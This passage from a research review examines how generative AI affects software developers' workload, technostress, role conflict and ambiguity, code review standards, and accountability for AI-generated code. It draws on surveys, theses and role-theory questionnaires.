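Developers also wore a wristband that recorded heart rate, sweating and skin temperature, which could have confirmed their ratings. Only one of 11 measures, the variation in skin temperature, helped predict mental load once the task and the use of AI were taken into account, and it helped very little. The finding that AI tasks are more demanding therefore still depends on the developers' own judgement.

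These developers were not yet mainly reviewers. They estimated that they spent 29% of a normal week writing code, more than on any other activity, followed by meetings, debugging and running tests. They expected their future work to involve more reasoning, knowledge of the customer's business and precise statements of what software should do. Two worried about relying on output they didn't fully understand.

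The participants were also more satisfied with the tools than with the tools' effect on their jobs. Nearly half disagreed that AI made them feel more fulfilled at work. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) argues that researchers should treat gains in productivity and well-being as related but distinct, and the SAP results illustrate why.

### Technostress

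Technostress is strain from using and adapting to technology. Researchers usually identify five causes: overload, when technology makes people work more or faster; invasion, when it intrudes on their private lives; complexity, when they feel their skills are inadequate; insecurity, when they fear losing their jobs to it; and uncertainty, when it keeps changing.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, asked 121 software professionals in 26 countries about their difficulties with AI. This is a preliminary study of written answers, and the statistical analysis is still to come. Two researchers grouped the answers into themes. A person could appear under several, and the table shows some of the most relevant.

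| Theme | People (of 121) |
|---|---|
| AI makes software harder to understand, control and maintain | 63 |
| AI creates extra work and intensifies demands | 59 |
| Technical work shifts from writing code to verifying and correcting it | 58 |
| AI makes a career in software less secure | 55 |
| AI makes technical decisions more uncertain and demanding | 36 |
| AI is an opportunity for the respondent's career | 29 |
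| No difficult experience with AI | 13 |

Nearly half described a shift towards checking, which is the most direct support in these surveys for the claim that developers are becoming reviewers. But they were answering a question about experiences, "if any", in which AI had made their work harder or changed it in ways that caused pressure or frustration. Someone who checks AI output for ten minutes a day could mention it as readily as someone who does so for five hours. The counts therefore reflect which difficulties come to mind, and probably overstate how large a part they play in people's jobs.

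The answers contained examples of overload, complexity, insecurity and uncertainty, but not of invasion. Several participants linked the overload to managers who expected faster delivery. One participant's bosses now gave out more work with less time to do it because they thought AI would speed everything up. In such cases, managers' targets add to the strain as much as the tool does. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output made the higher target explicit.

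Another participant feared that the job would become "just reviewing AI code all day". In answers about the future, 36 people expected AI to change developers' roles and responsibilities, and 31 felt pressure to keep retraining or move into another kind of work.

### Asking once and asking again

All five studies collected answers within a few days or months, and none compared the same developers' normal working lives before and after they adopted AI. A single round of answers can show how people feel and which complaints tend to occur together, but not which came first.

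If developers who report heavy demands also report more burnout, the demands may have worn them out, but people who are already burned out may also find an ordinary workload heavy. A third factor, such as a looming deadline or a bad manager, could cause both. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people under such pressure might also adopt AI differently, and they describe their results as associations, although their abstract uses causal wording. When people answer every question in one sitting, a bad day can lower all their ratings at once and make unrelated parts of the job look connected.

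Survey results also depend on who answers. A survey of working developers excludes anyone who burned out and left the profession, so it could miss the worst cases. Angry or enthusiastic users may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI than people who hardly think about it. Dasanayake et al. could not calculate a response rate because the nine organisations distributed the invitations themselves.

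The SAP diaries partly control for differences between people, because each developer rated tasks done with AI and tasks done without it, so a tendency to call everything exhausting would affect both sets of ratings. But the developers chose when to use AI, so the diaries can't separate the effect of the tool from the difficulty of the task.

When Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same engineers again, the engineers were still positive about their productivity, but their experience of the work had got worse, a combination that a single survey could not have shown. Ratings of time spent reviewing rose for 40% of engineers and fell for 23%. Only 8% moved towards both less writing and more reviewing, partly because 81% had already reported in the first round that they spent less time writing.

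Even these changes may have causes other than longer experience with AI. Between the two rounds, 82% of the engineers changed the combination of tools they used, and Vella and Blincoe had no comparison group of engineers without AI. Giving the tools to randomly chosen developers and questioning everyone repeatedly would deal with both problems. Vella and Blincoe cite a three-week trial of this kind, but its researchers recommended following people for six months to a year, and burnout could easily take that long to appear.

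## Role conflict and role ambiguity in development teams

Many of the complaints in these surveys concern what other people expect of a developer. A manager may want features sooner but still hold her responsible for faults, or nobody may have told her how closely to read an agent's code. Psychologists call the first problem role conflict and the second role ambiguity. They have studied both since the 1960s and have questionnaires that measure them. Nobody seems to have published a study that used these questionnaires with developers who use generative AI, so the evidence about development teams is indirect and comes mostly from interviews and from surveys on other topics.

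### Role theory and its scales

In *Organizational Stress* (1964), Robert Kahn and colleagues described a job as a set of expectations that managers, colleagues, customers and others send to the person who holds it. She acts on her own understanding of what they want, and their reactions shape what they ask for next. Role conflict arises when these expectations clash, and role ambiguity arises when people don't make them clear. Kahn and colleagues found that people with a lot of either were less satisfied with their jobs.

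Researchers usually classify role conflict by the source of the incompatible demands. The table lists the four types in *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict*, with invented examples from software development.

| Type | Source of the clash | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrasender | One person asks for incompatible things | A manager wants twice as many pull requests and a careful review of each |
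| Intersender | Different people ask for incompatible things | An author wants quick approval, while the security team wants the reviewer to read every line |
| Interrole | One person holds roles that clash | A developer has to finish her own change and also judge it as an outsider would |
| Person-role | The job clashes with what the person wants or values | Someone who became a developer to write code spends the day checking it |

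The types are easier to separate by definition than in people's answers. When 65 people answered 96 trial questions for that measure, their answers formed three groups instead of four, and a second study with 100 people had the same result.

Most research on role conflict and role ambiguity uses a questionnaire that Rizzo et al. published in 1970. According to QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a summary from a US centre that studies the child welfare workforce, it has six statements about ambiguity and eight about conflict. People rate how well each one describes their job on a scale from 1 to 7. The ambiguity statements cover whether workers know their responsibilities, how much authority they have and exactly what others expect of them. The conflict statements cover whether workers receive incompatible requests, work on unnecessary things or do work that one person will accept and another won't.

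The ambiguity statements describe a clear job, so researchers reverse their scores. McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a shorter version for students, includes a statement about being certain how one's employer will decide on a raise or promotion. Someone who rates it 2 gets 8 − 2 = 6 points for ambiguity. Rating the statement about working on unnecessary things 2 adds 2 points for conflict.

Rizzo et al. tested the questionnaire on managers and concluded that conflict and ambiguity were independent. Both tended to go with lower satisfaction, more anxiety and a stronger wish to leave. Later research cited by QIC-WD found a moderate positive correlation between the two. Part of the apparent independence may come from the wording, since one set of statements is favourable and the other mostly unfavourable. The Occupational Health Psychology Lab's *Role Stressor Scales*, a newer measure meant to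 fix problems in older ones, reverses half the statements in each set.

*An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* tested the 1970 questionnaire on 540 people in five samples and found that the wish to make a good impression affected answers about ambiguity but not about conflict. People may be more willing to complain about conflicting demands than to admit they don't know what their job is. If so, interviews and surveys of developers would miss more of the ambiguity than of the conflict.

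### Technology stress and role stress

Tarafdar, Qiang and colleagues (2007) connected role theory to technostress in *The Impact of Technostress on Role Stress and Productivity*. They surveyed users of information and communication technology in 223 organisations and fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several links between survey measures at once. People with more technostress also reported more role stress, and people with more of either reported lower productivity.

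If these links are causal, technostress lowers productivity directly and also by adding to role stress. Its total effect is then

total effect = c + a × b

where c is the direct effect of technostress on productivity, a is its effect on role stress, and b is the effect of role stress on productivity. Since a is positive while b and c are negative, both parts of the sum are negative. This is why Tarafdar and colleagues suggest that employers can undo some of the damage by reducing role conflict and role overload (having more to do than time allows), even if the technology stays the same. Their advice doesn't mention role ambiguity.

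A survey can't easily show which of the three came first. *Research on middle school teachers' technostress empowered by artificial intelligence* treats role conflict as the cause and finds that it increases technostress, mainly because AI has added to teachers' work. The influence could run both ways, with unclear or conflicting demands making a new tool more stressful and the tool then adding more demands.

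*Human–AI collaboration role ambiguity and university teachers' professional identity*, another study of teachers, defines a kind of ambiguity specific to AI. In Kahn and colleagues' theory, the uncertainty comes from what other people say or fail to say. The study adds uncertainty about where a person's job ends and the tool's begins: which tasks she may hand over, which decisions she should keep, and who is responsible for the result. Developers who use agents face the same three questions.

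Sun and Schmidt's 2018 study, cited by Melegati, linked role conflict and ambiguity to the productivity of development teams, but it predates generative AI tools. Two surveys of developers who use AI measured related factors, but not role conflict or ambiguity directly. De Souza Santos and colleagues measured technostress, career insecurity and emotional exhaustion. Feng and colleagues measured workload and pressure to use AI, and linked heavy demands to burnout.

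### Output targets against careful review

Demands for more output conflict with demands for careful review when the same employer makes both and developers have to meet them in the same hours. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output gave them no credit for reviewing, although the order doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. Developers elsewhere described the same conflict to de Souza Santos and colleagues. One had to deliver good work in very little time and was still responsible when the hurry caused problems. Another found that reviewing AI-generated code with subtle mistakes took longer than writing the feature from scratch would have.

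Such pressure seems common but far from universal. Of the 121 participants, 28 said AI sped up their work but also raised expectations or left them less time to learn, and 25 mentioned new pressures from employers when asked about their careers. The questions invited complaints, so the shares are probably lower in an ordinary workforce.

*Redefining the Developer Role* (Falck and Sundell, 2026), a master's thesis, draws on interviews with 25 developers, testers and managers at Husqvarna, a Swedish manufacturer of garden and forestry machines. Almost none of them reported pressure to deliver more, though several expected it later. Twenty thought AI saved them time, which they generally used to understand requirements better or to improve quality. Managers said that the standard for an acceptable first version of a product had risen. Some employees may have held back because Husqvarna hosted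 the research, but the interviews suggest that the clash depends on what managers do with the time a tool saves.

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, shows how reviewers may cope when the demands clash. It covers 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool and benefits if companies think they have a problem with reviewing. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports that half of respondents had seen pull requests per developer rise by at least 25% since adopting AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had got larger. Review had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%.

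Despite the extra volume, 82% said that developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% understood what a change was meant to do without following every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Many reviewers therefore seem to meet both demands only nominally, by looking at everything but reading less of it closely. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that people skim because nobody can read so much code line by line and still do the rest of their job.

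This fits what happened to written comments at the company with the target, though LeadDev asked for people's impressions and did not examine any reviews. Its sponsor's interest is another reason for caution. Reviewers also understood only part of many changes before AI, and the survey has no earlier figures for comparison.

### Author, reviewer and tester in one person

Code review separates the author, who wants to finish a change, from the reviewer, who looks for reasons to hold it back. A developer who works with an agent does some of both jobs, and often tests the result too. One developer at Husqvarna had started to view the job "as all roles at once". An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that everyone was now basically a full-stack engineer (someone who works on every part of a program), and that colleagues sometimes no longer needed to collaborate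 because AI helped them instead.

Role conflict is sharpest just before a deadline, when the developer who most needs the change merged also decides whether it is good enough to show to anyone. Even a developer with plenty of time has trouble checking her own understanding. Suppose customers of an online shop complain that it rejects their phone numbers, and she misreads this as a complaint about postcodes. She asks an agent to fix the postcode checker, reads the code, sees that it does what she asked, and writes a test, which passes. She has acted as author, reviewer and tester, and made the same mistake each time. A colleague who read the original complaint might have noticed the mistake.

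Some companies have copied this arrangement with AI agents. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code the agents had written. The analyst Paul Nashawaty told Kerner that the agent that generated the code shouldn't give it final approval. Most respondents (74%) said a person always or usually verified the problems an AI review tool reported. That catches false alarms, but a person who checks only the reported problems won't find the ones the tool missed.

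Developers differ on whether holding several roles makes the work harder. Some at Husqvarna thought AI could spare them from keeping so much information in mind or switching between tasks. Others thought the wider role might add to their stress and preferred to concentrate on one thing at a time. Combining roles also removes some contact with colleagues. A consultant interviewed for *Developers' Dilemma* (Zacharias, Popova and colleagues, 2026) valued having other people correct even trivial errors because it helped colleagues understand each other, and expected collaboration to suffer if AI took over these corrections.

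### Wanting to write code in a job of checking it

For some developers, the job conflicts with their professional identity, meaning the skills, values and experiences by which they define themselves at work. Melegati argues that AI will affect identity differently in different roles, and that developers have a particular reason to resist becoming testers.

Melegati's evidence is the low standing of testing. In an earlier survey of 220 software professionals in India, Canada, Cuba and China, respondents saw a career in testing as important, with chances to learn and plenty of jobs. But they also described the tester as "a second-class citizen" who has no part in decisions, struggles for recognition and takes the blame for poor quality. Many found the work tedious and less creative. Other research he cites found that developers consider testing mundane and prefer other tasks. If developers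 end up testing generated code, they will be doing work that many of them have looked down on, alongside professional testers.

This is a reasonable prediction, but those attitudes concern testing as a separate job, usually on code that other people wrote. A developer who tells an agent what to build still makes some of the decisions that testers complained about being left out of. Melegati proposes interviewing both groups to find out how they respond and how they come to see each other.

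Falck and Sundell asked the 18 developers in their study whether they saw themselves mainly as coders or as reviewers and architects. Nine chose reviewer or architect, seven chose coder and two were unsure. Most of those who still saw themselves as coders wrote embedded software, which runs inside machines, and they used AI least. The result is hard to use as evidence that developers are becoming reviewers, because the question grouped reviewers with architects. An architect decides how the parts of a system fit together, which is closer to what many developers hope to do than reading code all day.

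*AI in the Loop* (Brylander and Franz, 2026), another Swedish master's thesis, combines 11 interviews with a survey of 24 people and reports a less complete change. One interviewee had not written a line of code for months, while others only expected to move towards reviewing. None of the survey respondents strongly agreed that they had shifted from coding to reviewing.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they worked with AI, they talked to colleagues less often, reached deep concentration less often and felt less in control of the code. The differences were larger for more experienced engineers. Code reviews were also less important when engineers worked with AI, which seems to conflict with the idea that they are becoming reviewers. Participants may not have counted reading their own AI's output as review. Vella and Blincoe gave the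 same explanation for the small rise in reviewing among the engineers they studied.

Experience may also affect which part of the job feels threatened. Melegati summarises a study of 11 engineers at one large company, in which junior engineers worried about their ownership of the code and freedom to act, while senior engineers worried about their responsibility for it and control over it. In *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Work Systems*, Balasuriya, Hjalmarsson Jordanius and Juell-Skielse (2026) describe a less threatening division, in which juniors use AI to work faster and learn, while seniors use it to think about architecture and difficult problems.

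In *At What Cost?*, a position paper without new data, Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) warn that going from creator to reviewer may reduce developers' autonomy and satisfaction. They also point out that few companies measure the effort of supervising AI, so a developer could be doing more of the work she likes least without any record of it. Whether a developer feels a conflict depends on what she wanted from the job, and none of these studies surveyed people about that before they began using AI.

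### Who answers for generated code

Developers largely agree that a person has to answer for code that an AI system writes. Most practitioners surveyed by Dasanayake et al. held developers accountable for it, and 39 of the 44 wanted people to keep control of final decisions. Three quarters of Brylander and Franz's survey respondents did not think responsibility for decisions about code had shifted to AI. One of their interviewees said "you can never blame an AI agent".

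There is less agreement about which person should be accountable. LeadDev asked survey respondents about a case in which one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. When asked who was accountable for how the change behaved once customers were using it, 48% chose the person who had requested it, 14% chose the person who had approved it and 38% chose neither. If people within a single company are split in the same way, someone could be surprised to be held accountable for a fault they thought was a colleague's responsibility.

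Making the requester responsible for an agent's change works best if the requester can read the code. A product manager who asks for a change may know what customers need but be unable to tell whether the change exposes their data. Making the approver responsible gives the duty to someone who can read the code, but a reviewer with twice as many pull requests has less time for each one.

Clear responsibility can be stressful too. In the survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues, 22 people described having less ownership of the code, or less control over it, while remaining responsible for it. One complained of lacking a deep understanding of code that AI had written. These people face something closer to role conflict than role ambiguity. They know they will get the blame, but their job requires them to vouch for code without giving them the time or knowledge to do it properly.

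### What counts as an adequate review

Reviewers can also be unsure how much checking is enough. Only 14% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said their organisations applied guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself.

The 14% probably understates how many developers know what to do, because a team that sets its own rules can have clear ones. Its members may even prefer them to a company-wide standard. Inconsistent guidelines cause more trouble, because a reviewer can follow them and still find that her manager expected something else. Reviewers who work for several teams would notice the differences most.

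Two common standards for a good review lead to opposite judgements of the same work. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), an article about another of its surveys, describes the developer's job as moving from reading line by line to checking intent and guiding the AI. The 58% who understood the purpose of a change but not every detail were doing their job by that standard, but by the older standard of reading every line, they were approving code they didn't fully understand. Reviewers whose company hasn't chosen between the two can't know whether they are reviewing carefully enough.

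Of the respondents, 68% said that reviewers didn't consistently know which changes deserved closer reading. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the system's design and how much it could break. Feedback is also scarce. Almost a quarter of the organisations tracked no measures of code review, and only 22% tracked defects that got past reviewers and reached customers. More (30%) counted the tokens their AI tools used, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. Without a record of missed defects, managers have little basis for telling reviewers whether they are doing well. The ambiguity scales measure, among other things, whether people know how their work will be judged.

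General policies on AI seem to be clearer than review standards. Of the 121 people in the technostress survey, 62 called their employer's AI policy very or extremely clear, 21 called it slightly clear or not clear at all, and eight said there was none. Most of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Walking the Tightrope of LLMs for Software Development* (Ferino, Hoda and colleagues, 2025) worked for companies that allowed AI tools. Permission to use a tool doesn't establish how thoroughly developers should check its output. A testing manager in the study by Zacharias and colleagues wanted management to define how people could use AI and what they must not do with it.

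### Where developers', testers', designers' and managers' jobs end

Software companies have spent decades dividing up the work that developers used to do. IT Revolution's *The Specialisation Trap* (2026), a conference talk, describes how product owners (who decide what a team should build) took over requirements, architects took design, and quality engineers took testing. Many developers were left mainly with writing code, the part that AI can most easily automate. Widening developers' roles would reverse some of that division.

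At Husqvarna, developers had begun to take on tasks that used to belong to product owners and project managers, such as gathering requirements. Most participants, including the managers, expected these roles to merge. People in other roles are also starting to program. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, an engineer described product managers who now build a working demonstration first, because building one takes so little effort. LeadDev reported in 2025 that designers at the consultancy Publicis Sapient could change colours and layouts in the code without waiting for an engineer.

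LeadDev's *AI is changing how software teams work together* (2025) also covers a Stanford University study of 39 software professionals who built products on top of generative AI. Designers, product managers and engineers all had an interest in the wording of the prompts that controlled these products' behaviour, so they wrote and revised them together. They could no longer each finish a part and pass it on. Hari Subramonyam, one of the researchers, called this a model of "joint authorship". Joint work can reduce misunderstandings, but it makes it harder to say whose job it is to fix a prompt when the product does not work as intended.

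Some of Brylander and Franz's interviewees said that their formal roles and responsibilities had not changed, even though they now did their daily work differently. A developer whose contract and annual review still describe writing code may not know whether her employer values the hours she spends on requirements or on checking an agent's output.

Differences in skill also limit how far roles can merge. O'Reilly reports a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone about equally to come up with ideas, but people whose skills were far from the task did 13% worse than specialists at carrying them out. A product manager's demonstration may therefore explain an idea well but not be good enough to release. If a team doesn't say whether a demonstration is meant for explanation or release, developers have to find out for themselves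 whether to finish the manager's code or start again.

### Wider roles that people welcomed, and rules that divide the work

In role theory, a wider job is a problem only if its demands conflict or are unclear. Several participants at Husqvarna said they were becoming generalists, with responsibilities in more than one area. One of Brylander and Franz's interviewees described a role that had expanded because AI made the work more efficient, while the formal responsibilities stayed the same.

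Some managers are enthusiastic about wider roles. Renuka Nadkarni, chief product officer at the networking company Aryaka, told LeadDev that every team member could now develop, prototype and test ideas, whatever their formal role, and that productivity had increased. Rakesh Ravuri of Publicis Sapient said that overlapping roles caused some tension, for instance when a specialist had to deal with a designer's faulty change, and advised managers to prepare for this. Both were describing their own companies, and the article gives no figures for productivity or for how the specialists felt. Wider roles are also less welcome when they result from staff cuts. One participant in the technostress survey had to take over data science work after layoffs.

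Most attempts to define who does what divide the work by risk or by stage. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) makes pull request authors responsible for supplying evidence that the code works, such as automated tests and a manual check. Reviewers can then concentrate on risk, on whether the change does what the team intended, and on who is accountable for it. This would reduce ambiguity about each person's role and stop authors from passing untested code to their colleagues, but it wouldn't give reviewers more time.

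CodeRabbit releases most of its low-risk changes to customers without human review. According to Gill, the company records the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must then have their work reviewed by a human until their record improves. For other companies, Gill recommends that an engineer who owns the relevant part of the system always review changes to payments, access rights, databases and the interfaces between programs. CodeRabbit's rules make the author responsible for judging risk and give her a reason to judge it honestly. But she must also admit that her own change is risky when she may be in a hurry to release it, so the conflict between the roles of author and reviewer remains.

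These arrangements are all reported without measured effects. *Technostress and generative AI in the workplace*, a set of interviews with young professionals, likewise calls clear roles and responsibilities essential without testing what happens when an employer introduces them. A company could test this by introducing new review rules in some teams a few months before others, and giving all the teams the role conflict and ambiguity questionnaire before and after the first teams switch. Comparing how the two groups' answers and the number of defects reaching customers changed would show whether clearer duties reduced confusion and improved the work.
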